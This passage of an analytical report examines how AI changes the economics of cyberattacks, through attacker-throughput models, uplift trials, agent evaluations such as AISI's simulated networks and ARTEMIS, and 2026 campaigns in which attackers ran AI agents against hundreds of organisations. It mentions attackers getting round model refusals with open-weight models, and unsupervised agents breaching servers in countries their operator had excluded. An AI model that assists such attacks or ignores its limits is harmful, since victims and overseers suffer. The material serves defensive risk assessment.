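Requiring AI to help with *every* limiting step resembles Phetmanee's rule for a chain of stages. It seems too strict for a lone attacker, who can use the hours saved on one step for another. The requirement fits better when the limiting step needs something that extra hours can't supply, such as a fresh list of vulnerable companies.

### When both sides invest more

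Defenders can use AI as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding *zero-days*, which are software flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, then the number that only the attacker knows is on average

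A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker and a defender each find 10 at random, the attacker will have, on average, nine that the defender missed. If better tools let each side find 30, the attacker will have 21. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, but later helps the defender, who misses fewer and fewer flaws.

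The formula assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws while they search. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. They think defenders would clearly benefit in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones.

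*Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that running the most capable models could cost too much for defenders to check all of their systems, while an attacker could still afford to check one part. Flaws may also go unfixed after they are found. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws in browser extensions, only one developer replied and fixed the problem.

### Running out of easy targets

A sensible attacker starts with the best targets, so extra attempts go to worse ones. If the patient attacker's original 20 attempts succeed 5% of the time and the 51 additional ones only 2% of the time, the expected number of successes is about two a year. That is twice as many as without AI, but fewer than the 3.6 expected if every attempt had a 5% chance. Worse targets can't make the gain negative, because the attacker can still attack only the original 20 companies. But the attacker may not want to make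 all 51 extra attempts, because at a 2% success rate, an attempt that costs $1,500 is profitable only if a success brings in more than $75,000.

In a talk on the limits attackers face, Herley pointed out that independent attackers also compete for the same victims, which lowers the return for each of them. An expert panellist quoted in the Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* described this happening with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. When a cheap new way in appears, gangs scan the internet for vulnerable organisations and attacks spike. After a couple of weeks the gangs have "used up" the victims, and attacks subside until the next flaw appears.

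Making attackers faster increases the number of victims by a larger factor when a flaw is available only briefly, because the attackers are less likely to run out of targets. Suppose 1,000 companies share a flaw and ten gangs each breach ten of them a week. If the companies all install a fix after four weeks, there are 400 victims. If AI makes every gang 3.6 times faster, they breach all 1,000 companies in under three weeks, so the number of victims rises only 2.5-fold. But if the companies install the fix after one week, the gangs don't run out of targets, and the number of victims rises the full 3.6-fold, from 100 to 360.

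AI can also create more targets. It makes smaller companies worth attacking, as the profitability rule shows, and it can find flaws in software that nobody has examined. An attacker who uses AI only to work through an existing list faster will run out of targets sooner than one who also uses it to find new ones.

### Detection, fixes and shared warnings

Extra attempts can hurt the attacker's other attempts by alerting defenders. Suppose the attacker relies on one secret flaw, and each attempt has a 2% chance of revealing it, after which every company fixes it at once. An attacker who plans 20 attempts can expect to make about 17 before losing the flaw. One who plans 71 can expect to make about 38, so planning 3.6 times as many attempts yields only 2.3 times as many usable ones. An attacker who continues until the flaw is fixed will make 50 attempts on average, however fast they work.

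Herley notes that mass attacks are especially easy to see, and that they alert rival attackers as well as defenders. In an example from the Golden Gate Institute, one employee reports a scam email, and the company's email administrator can then block similar messages to everyone else. An attacker can avoid this by spreading messages across many companies, but only if those companies don't share warnings. A firm that provides email or security services to thousands of customers can protect all of them after one customer reports an attack.

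A single well-protected organisation can withstand a huge number of attempts. Lohn calculates the odds for 100,000 attackers, who each learn from their failures, against an organisation with 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of detection, after which the defender repairs everything. The chance that even one of the 100,000 gets through is less than 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would roughly double that chance, but doubling the number of defences would cut it to around one in 100 million. Lohn doesn't count the benefit that repairs made after one attack may stop other attackers. But few small businesses have 15 separate defences or the staff to repair them all, and an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can choose a weaker one.

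Warnings help less if AI varies each attack. Carlini and colleagues think fake login pages written by a model would be hard to detect because they lack a common pattern. AI could also find new flaws to replace the ones defenders fix. An attacker who can easily find another flaw has less reason to save the current one for a few valuable targets. But the Golden Gate Institute thinks an AI agent less skilled than a human intruder might send more traffic between the victim's network and its controller, which would make it easier to notice.

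Defenders often can't react as quickly as these examples assume. According to the Golden Gate Institute, a company has to test a software update before installing it, because a faulty update can disrupt the business. A provider that hastily blocks a new attack may also block legitimate customers. Attackers can try an unreliable tool and discard it if it fails. Their advantage is greatest while tools are changing quickly, and against the companies that are slowest to adapt.

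### Turning access into money

An attacker who steals twice as many passwords doesn't necessarily earn twice as much. Herley explains that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore send the money through "mules", people who receive it in their own accounts and pass it on in a form that can't be reversed. Each mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. If a gang has enough mules for 50 transfers a month, stealing a fifty-first password adds nothing to that month's income. Herley cites the shortage of mules as one reason stolen bank details sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

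Extra supply also lowers prices. Herley argued that once attackers automate the theft of something, it becomes a commodity and its price falls. Mass attackers can respond by stealing more, because each additional victim costs them almost nothing. Attackers who spend time on each victim can't do this, so they earn less per victim while their costs stay the same. If AI enables many people to break into small companies, the price of that access will probably fall too, making some attacks unprofitable.

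Some crimes avoid the shortage of mules. Victims pay ransomware gangs directly, and the Golden Gate Institute notes that payment isn't a bottleneck when it goes through a blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The Institute suggests that AI could also help victims pay, as a customer service agent would, but thinks negotiating the sale of stolen data would require more capable AI.

AI might also raise the value of each victim. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company, and asked it to describe whom each employee was writing to. Without further help, it identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, information a blackmailer could use. Reading all the emails with this model would have cost several thousand dollars, which was too expensive for wide use at the time. If the price falls far enough, criminals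 could earn more from the victims they already have, and more companies and people would become worth attacking.

### Particular targets and unwanted attention

One of the Golden Gate Institute's panellists said that intelligence services can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, but that they generally lack information about the target. A failed operation can also expose sources and methods that took years to develop. An agency in this position gains little from being able to make three times as many attempts. It might use the time saved to spy on more organisations, but only if it has analysts who can read what it steals.

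Some attackers hold back because they fear the response. States worry about sanctions or a counterattack, knowing that their own systems are vulnerable, and criminals worry about the police. The Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its partners attacked a children's hospital. A gang like this may limit how many attacks it carries out, or avoid certain victims, however much time AI saves it.

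The time AI saves can weaken this restraint, because a gang that can make money from many small companies doesn't have to attack a hospital or a pipeline, and may attract less attention for the same income. The Institute expects more prosecution only if the number of victims rises a lot or the attacks hit major organisations. It also warns that AI could give sophisticated methods to people who care less about the consequences, and that states may stop holding back in a war.

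### When volume overwhelms defenders

More attacks can also make each one *more* likely to succeed. Security software produces alerts, and people have to decide which are real. Suppose a team can investigate 50 alerts a day and receives 40. It stops 80% of the intruders whose alerts it investigates, so one in five gets past. If alerts rise to 100 a day, the team can investigate only half of them and stops 40% of intruders, so three in five get past. An attacker whose p was 5% would now have a p of 15%, if nothing else changed.

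Irregular expects alert overload to be the first problem inside organisations as attacks increase, because both attacks and ordinary activity trigger alerts, and human analysts can handle only so many. The Golden Gate Institute points out that even false alarms from a company's own new security tool can overwhelm the team and cause it to miss real attacks. Neither source gives data on how often this happens or how much it raises attackers' success rate.

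The effect depends on where the extra attempts go. If the patient attacker makes 51 more attempts against 51 different companies, no company's security team will notice much difference. Teams become overloaded when many attackers speed up at once, when one attacker floods a single organisation, or when thousands of companies rely on the same security provider. In the last case, the provider can warn all its customers about an attack, but it can also fall behind for all of them.

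AI can also help defenders handle alerts. Lohn suggests that if AI investigates false alarms with little effort, defenders could make their systems more sensitive and catch attacks they would otherwise have ignored. In the example above, a tool that correctly dismissed half of the 100 alerts would leave the team with the 50 it can handle and return p to 5%. If the tool also wrongly dismissed some real attacks, part of the increase in p would remain.

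## Controlled tests of time saved and of unattended attacks

The patient attacker's 28 hours and 5% success rate are invented, but controlled tests can provide measured figures. One kind of test times people doing the same tasks with and without AI, which helps estimate how much sooner an attacker might finish an attempt and how much throughput might rise as a result. The other kind gives an agent a target and leaves it to work alone. It measures the success rate, p, and each attempt's duration and cost, which matter most to an attacker whose agents do nearly all the work.

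### People with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, including some with a background in cybersecurity. The challenges formed three complete attack chains and involved attacking networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using software flaws. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the control group had no AI.

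Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The differences in speed and most of the differences in success were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

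The patient attacker can already finish an attack without AI, so the technical participants are the closer match. If the true throughput gain were a factor of 1.4, 20 attempts a year would become 28, and at a 5% success rate, expected successes would rise from 1 to 1.4 a year.

Even that may be too high, because the 1.4 covers only people who completed a challenge, while an attacker also spends time on attempts that fail. Suppose an attacker gives up after eight hours, and three in ten attempts succeed, taking 4.4 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. The other seven last the full eight hours with or without AI. AI makes the successful attempts 2.2 times as fast, but it shortens the average attempt only from 6.9 hours to 6.2, a throughput gain of 1.1. The 1.4 could also be too low, because some people in the AI group may have finished only because they had help. If they were slower than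 the rest, they would have made AI look less useful than it was.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think this help gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, and they advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. Persistence raises p but takes time, so a beginner who works for eight hours instead of quitting after one is more likely to break in but will get through fewer targets.

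Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers can avoid some of this delay with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes tests of two such models in which safeguards barely interfered. The better one performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

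The models in the RAND trial were soon out of date. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. A person wrote simple prompts that required no real security knowledge and stepped in when a process hung. Even watching the screen throughout would have taken less than an hour per challenge, whereas people with chatbots had failed to solve the challenges when given eight hours. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. Attackers may likewise find it quicker to break into a system that someone else has already compromised.

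A hacking contest called NeuroGrid provides a larger comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes how teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. The analysis covers 958 human-only teams and 120 that used AI agents under human oversight. The teams with agents completed significantly more challenges, but the organisers did not assign AI to teams at random, so the teams that used it may have been better to begin with.

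### From more code to more finished software

An attacker who saves time on one task still has to use that time to complete more attempts. Researchers can't easily observe whether criminals do this, but many software developers do comparable work in public. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

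The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without AI. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by A, and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

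(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly a stage's output responds to the supply from the stage before it. The exponent ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ measures how easily extra supply can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it. For example, if θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

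In this model, a tool that helps near the end of the chain raises final output more than an equally powerful tool at the start. AI that speeds up negotiations with victims might therefore be worth more to a ransomware gang than AI that writes malware faster.

The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. A developer who saves ten hours of coding could spend them reviewing and releasing software, just as the lone attacker under Amdahl's law moves saved hours to other steps. But the 30% increase in releases is a measurement that doesn't depend on the model, so it already reflects whatever developers did with the time they saved, including any they took off.

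The patient attacker's attempts would rise from 20 to 26 a year if they increased as much as releases did, and to 56 if they increased as much as commits did. There are reasons to expect more than 26. A criminal may earn money from each extra victim, while a salaried developer may earn nothing from an extra release. Attackers can also tolerate more errors than developers can.

AI could help a gang break into more companies without helping it collect more ransoms. Demirer and colleagues also found a similar pattern in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, and sharply in Apple's App Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The researchers couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people just hadn't discovered them.

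Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software. They also cite a 2025 randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% *less* productive, so the evidence is mixed even within software.

### Agents alone on a simulated network

"The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so AISI expects it would do better with a higher one.

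The newer version that finished 6 of 10 runs in May had the same name as the earlier one, which confused people. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal version from a much stronger "April" version, which went to participants in the Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs when AISI first tested it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and 3 of 10 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a later AISI chart on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the network.

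With only ten runs per version, the difference could be due to luck. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally reliable, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, which suggests that it was stronger.

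The agents replace up to 20 hours of an expert's work, but they do only part of a full attack because each run begins with access to the network. Suppose the patient attacker's 100 hours consist of 80 to get into a company and 20 to take over its network. If an agent does the second part and needs one hour of supervision, an attempt takes 81 hours and the throughput gain is only 1.23. If the agent also succeeds just 60% as often as the attacker would have, the expected number of successes falls by about a quarter. The attacker could make up for this by running the agent again from the same starting point, provided nobody notices the first try. If the runs are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, at least one of two tries succeeds 84% of the time.

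AISI uses shorter tasks to estimate how much work a person can hand over at once. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in an expert's time, that it completes with a given reliability. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, so the tests were too short to show where its reliability begins to drop. If the trend carries over to real attacks, an operator will need to step in less often and will spend less time supervising each attempt.

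### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines and the clutter of everyday use, which simulations lack. Ten professionals searched for vulnerabilities for up to ten hours each, starting with the access a student would have. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, also built an agent system called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a checking component tests their findings before submitting them. The researchers scored ARTEMIS's first ten hours of work the same way as the professionals' work.

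One version of ARTEMIS, which used several companies' models and cost $59 an hour, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Another version used only GPT-5, cost $18 an hour and beat five of them. The paper's abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but that figure applies to the GPT-5 version, not the one that came second.

| | ARTEMIS, several models | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | Professionals |
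|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $59 | $18 | $60 |
| Valid findings in ten hours | 9 | 6 | 3 to 13 |
| Share of reports that were valid | 82% | 55% | 75% to 100% |
| Cost per valid finding | $66 | $30 | $46 to $200 |

The last row is the cost of ten hours divided by the number of valid findings. It counts all findings equally, although some were far more serious than others.

It also leaves out the cost of false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the site had only redirected it to the login page. Each version submitted 11 reports. If a person paid $60 an hour needed an hour to check each one, the cost per valid finding would rise to about $140 for both versions, and the cheaper version would lose its advantage. An attacker who can test findings automatically would avoid much of this cost.

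ARTEMIS ran up to eight agents at once, and an average of 2.8. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS sent an agent to investigate while the others carried on. One professional, by contrast, noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. All the agents worked on the same network, so they helped ARTEMIS find more in ten hours but did not increase the number of targets.

ARTEMIS had trouble with programs that require a mouse and a screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool that ARTEMIS missed for this reason. The researchers later gave the GPT-5 version hints about this flaw and three others it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that a failure to recognise vulnerabilities, rather than a lack of technical skill, held ARTEMIS back. An experienced attacker might therefore raise an agent's success rate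 a lot by spending a few minutes giving it hints.

The other agent systems did much worse than ARTEMIS did with some of the same models. OpenAI's Codex stopped within 20 minutes, and Claude Code refused the task. A test of a model in one agent system can therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could do with it in another.

### What one success costs

The average cost of a success is

cost per success = cost per run / p

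Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that testers should report this figure alongside the success rate, because a 1% success rate sounds harmless until the reader learns that a run costs $1. It gives two examples from Irregular's own tests of a leading model. In one, the model had to exploit a misuse of cryptography, and in the other, it had to move through a network and use a publicly known flaw. The table compares them with a human expert taking over The Last Ones in 20 hours at $60 an hour, assuming the expert always succeeds.

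| Task | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | $3.81 | 1.7% | $224 |
| Network movement and a public flaw | $40.18 | 4.16% | $965 |
| The Last Ones, human expert | $1,200 | 100% (assumed) | $1,200 |

Someone who tries each target once pays $3.81 or $40.18 per target. The higher figures are the average cost per successful attack. The actual cost depends heavily on luck. At a 1.7% success rate, $224 buys about 59 runs, which have only a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 175 runs and costs $667.

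The success rates are uncertain. A rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 runs. If that is how it was calculated, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

A 100-million-token run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Neither model had finished The Last Ones when Mythos Preview first did, so dividing $85 by Mythos Preview's success rate would combine one model's price with another's results. If a model succeeded in 30% of runs, hiring the expert would be cheaper once a run cost more than $360. At a 60% success rate, the limit would be $720.

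AISI estimated that a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $1.19, but the model did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. On easier tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus. An attacker with many easy targets might therefore prefer the cheaper, less capable model.

The cost per success also depends on how long the attacker lets each run continue. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average. AISI and Irregular found that as the limit increases, the cost per success on difficult tasks first falls, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens mostly go to runs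 that have already gone wrong.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run uses its full allowance, 100 million tokens are enough for 50 short runs, with an expected 2.5 successes, or two long runs, with an expected 0.6. An attacker with many targets would do better to give up early on each, while a spy interested in only one organisation would have reason to keep going.

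Supervision can reverse this result. Suppose each run also takes half an hour of the attacker's time, worth $30, and that tokens cost $0.40 for a short run and $10 for a long one. A success then costs about $610 with short runs and $130 with long ones. As computing gets cheaper, the attacker's time makes up a larger share of the cost.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, likewise object to judging security agents by their best performance on a generous budget, since every reasoning step and tool call costs money. But price is a poor guide to risk when failure has serious consequences for the attacker. Irregular notes that a failed attempt can alert the target, permanently close that route into the system, or cause political trouble. A state attacking one well-guarded system may care much more about succeeding within a few tries than about saving a few hundred dollars.

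### Missing defenders and repeated targets

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. ARTEMIS was tested on a real university network, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. These conditions make p higher than it would be in most real attacks.

A rough calculation shows how much defenders could matter. Suppose an attacker gets into one company in ten, and an agent then takes over the network 60% of the time if nobody interferes, so 6% of attacks succeed. If each of the 32 steps also has a 3% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack, the agent completes them all unnoticed only 38% of the time, and the overall success rate falls to 2.3%. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but note that such tests are more expensive and their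 results depend on how good the defenders are.

Ten runs on one network also can't replace runs against ten different targets. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests on real software and hardware that are meant to come closer to that variety. The testers plant no flaws and know of no set route to the goal, but they keep the conditions the same for each model so that results are comparable.

### Speed and success rates rise together

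Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, and Sol solved 34. On a separate set of long, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra. Assuming the same price per token, successful FrontierCyber runs were also substantially cheaper with Astra. A better model can therefore raise the success probability p and make each attempt cheaper.

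The two improvements multiply, so if the success rate rises 2.2-fold, as it did on the multi-stage attacks, and the cost of a run halves, the cost per success falls by 77%. The patient attacker's success rate may therefore rise above 5% after a switch to a better model. With 71 attempts a year, a 2.2-fold increase in that rate would raise the expected number of successes from 3.6 to 7.8.

It is much less clear whether p would rise that much against a defended company. In Irregular's tests of evasion, Sol succeeded 51% of the time and Astra 52%, and Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. Against companies that watch their networks closely, the success rate may have changed little, and attackers would gain mainly from attacking more of them.

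## Campaigns against many targets

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacker had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 companies. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) called it one of the first reported cases of AI in a large-scale cybercrime operation. In 2026 investigators described several larger campaigns, each run by one attacker or a small team. The investigators' reports give rough counts of attempts and successes against real companies, which have defences and run different software.

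Three of these campaigns used Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. The operator names a target and a goal, such as administrator access to a website. The agents share what they find and keep working until they reach the goal, they run out of time or options, or the operator stops them.

### Over 1,200 online shops in three weeks

*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a report from the security company NorForge, described more than 20 Cairn control panels that were open to anyone online and probably belonged to attackers. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to the same Chinese-speaking operation. The operation wanted lasting access to the payment systems of online shops, mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia, and it apparently fed targets to the agents automatically. A typical task listed shops with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, where a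 program had already checked that visitors could place orders.

NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters story based on NorForge's findings, reports that the attacker began on 25 September 2026 and that by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and the whole campaign used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens.

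Based on the round figures, about 8% of attempts succeeded, at a cost of about $4.20 per target and $50 per success. These costs cover only the AI, not servers, the attacker's own time or the work of choosing targets. The success rate is not far from the 5% invented for the patient attacker, but this attacker made 1,200 attempts in three weeks, compared with the patient attacker's 71 a year with AI.

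Little's law gives an estimate of how many attempts were under way at once. If every attempt took 23 hours and the campaign lasted 21 days, the average was

1,200 × 23 / (21 × 24) ≈ 55

or about four per panel. But Reuters gives the 23 hours only for successful break-ins. If the failed attempts lasted five hours each, the average would be about 15. If the agents kept trying for 50 hours before they gave up, it would be about 114.

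### An earlier campaign, perhaps by the same attacker

Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, described a similar campaign that Gambit Security reconstructed from the attacker's own server. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects in Cairn and compromised at least 27 companies "to varying degrees", but Reuters put the number of companies breached at 25. Таралеж's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни*, a Bulgarian article relaying Forbes, says that the attacker targeted up to 100 organisations, entered at least 30 sites and spent about $8,000. Sela puts the total cost at $12,000–18,000 over about seven weeks.

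The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of scanning one target, including targets the attacker failed to breach, so the cost per breach was higher. The attacker spent about $7,000 in the four weeks to 25 August, and Sela's total implies about $240 to $520 a day for the following three weeks. At that rate, the six days in September cost between $1,400 and $3,100, or roughly $50 to $120 for each of the 27 companies.

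If each project had a different company as its target, at least 26% succeeded, about three times the rate in NorForge's case. The true rate may be higher, because someone had deleted the records of 57 of the 105 projects. But the attacker had probably already screened some of these targets for flaws. In late August the attacker ran a separate AI tool 146 times to search 138 websites and other hosts for flaws, then gave some of the results to Cairn. The 26% figure counts only the Cairn projects, so it leaves out the sites where the search found nothing useful.

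The same searches took 633 hours of scanning time in total but finished within 195 hours, so an average of 3.2 were running at once. The attacker typed 1,951 short prompts into the program that coordinated the campaign, or only a few per target, according to Sela.

NorForge and Gambit may have been watching the same person. Both campaigns attacked online shops through Cairn, with instructions in Chinese and a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude models. Gambit published its report on 22 September and took steps to get the attacker's servers shut down. The campaign NorForge observed began three days later, so the same attacker could have moved to new servers. But anyone can download Cairn, and in an unrelated case covered by The Hacker News' *China-Nexus JadeProx Uses New TriBack Loader in Government and Healthcare Attacks* (2026), the security firm Group-IB warned that hackers linked to China share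 tools so freely that finding the same tools in two attacks doesn't show that the same operator ran both. The reports describe two campaigns, but an estimate of the number of people attacking this way should not count them as two attackers.

The third Cairn campaign had a different purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks it was probably intelligence-gathering linked to China. In August and September 2026, one operator or a small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, including chip suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. The attackers gained access to 10 of the organisations or took data from them. They succeeded in 40% of operations but against 53% of organisations, because they retried some targets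 with a stronger model after a weaker one failed.

Unit 42 judged that AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. People still did some of the preparation. One task began with a list of the target's remote-access addresses and shared passwords, which someone must have collected beforehand.

### One flaw, 395 organisations

The online shops had different weaknesses, and Sela says the agents mostly found a different way into each. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, described a campaign in which every break-in relied on flaws in the same product, PaperCut's software for managing printers. PaperCut published a warning about the flaws on 27 August 2026. On 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI to work on the flaws and broke into a real server just under four hours later. The next morning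 the attacker set hundreds of agents to work. By the following afternoon they had compromised at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. SC Media reports that another security firm, Blackpoint, observed the same campaign separately.

At the start, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. At that pace they would have reached about 1,500 in an hour, but they reached only 78. Attempts that start together can also finish together, so a burst like this is a poor measure of throughput.

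The 395 break-ins relied on the same flaw in PaperCut, so the outcomes for different organisations were correlated. An organisation that had installed PaperCut's fix was safe from this attack however many agents the attacker had, and most of the others were exposed to the same working method. The break-ins are therefore closer to one success than to 395 as evidence of how well the attacker would do with another flaw. Unit 42 recovered the log of an attack that failed. A DeepSeek agent listed 84 systems that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found one that looked vulnerable but could not break into it. The agent then started looking for a flaw that affected more systems.

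GreyNoise also reports that the agents collected credentials on 280 of the 440 servers, but the attacker took full control of the network at only 12 organisations. In those 12 cases, the final step took between 5 and 144 minutes. The attacker didn't follow up on many of the others straight away, and for some victims, days passed between the first break-in and the next step. AI had given the attacker access to more victims than they were ready to exploit, so the bottleneck had moved to a later stage, as in Phetmanee's chain.

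The agents, left unsupervised, also broke into servers in countries the attacker had told them to avoid. The list had 28 countries, including Russia, China and Kazakhstan, and GreyNoise counted 20 compromised servers in eight of them, including one each in China and Kazakhstan. An attacker who excludes certain countries to avoid trouble with their police can't rely on agents to follow the list.

### Firewalls and AI companies

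In early 2026 Amazon reported a campaign against FortiGate firewalls, devices that control the traffic between a company's network and the internet. The Machine Herald's *AI-Augmented Threat Actor Breached 600 FortiGate Firewalls in Five Weeks*, an AI-written article that relays Amazon's findings, reports more than 600 devices breached in 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker was a Russian speaker with limited skills who wanted money and used DeepSeek and Claude. Cyberwarzone quotes Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, who blamed management pages left open to the internet and weak passwords with no second check. The attacker didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. These break-ins also had a common cause, although each company had chosen its own weak password.

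Amazon found that when this attacker met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one. An attacker who will take any victim has reason to do this.

An actor that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 targeted about thirty AI companies in four days. The table lists this case alongside the others, with a dash for each missing figure.

| Campaign | Targets tried | Breached | Period (2026) | Cost of AI | Who counted |
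|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops (Cairn) | Over 1,200 sites | Over 100 companies | About three weeks from 25 September | About $5,000 | NorForge, via NDTV |
| Online retailers (Cairn and other tools) | 105 projects | At least 27 companies | 10–15 September | $12,000–18,000 over about seven weeks | Gambit, in the report by Sela |
| Spying (Cairn) | At least 19 organisations | 10 organisations | August and September | — | Unit 42, via Help Net Security |
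| PaperCut | 1,005 possible addresses, later revised | 395 identified organisations | 31 August–2 September | — | GreyNoise |
| FortiGate | — | Over 600 devices | 11 January–18 February | — | Amazon, via The Machine Herald |
| AI companies (GTG-50020) | About 30 companies | — | Four days | — | Anthropic |

### Attackers who use someone else's AI account

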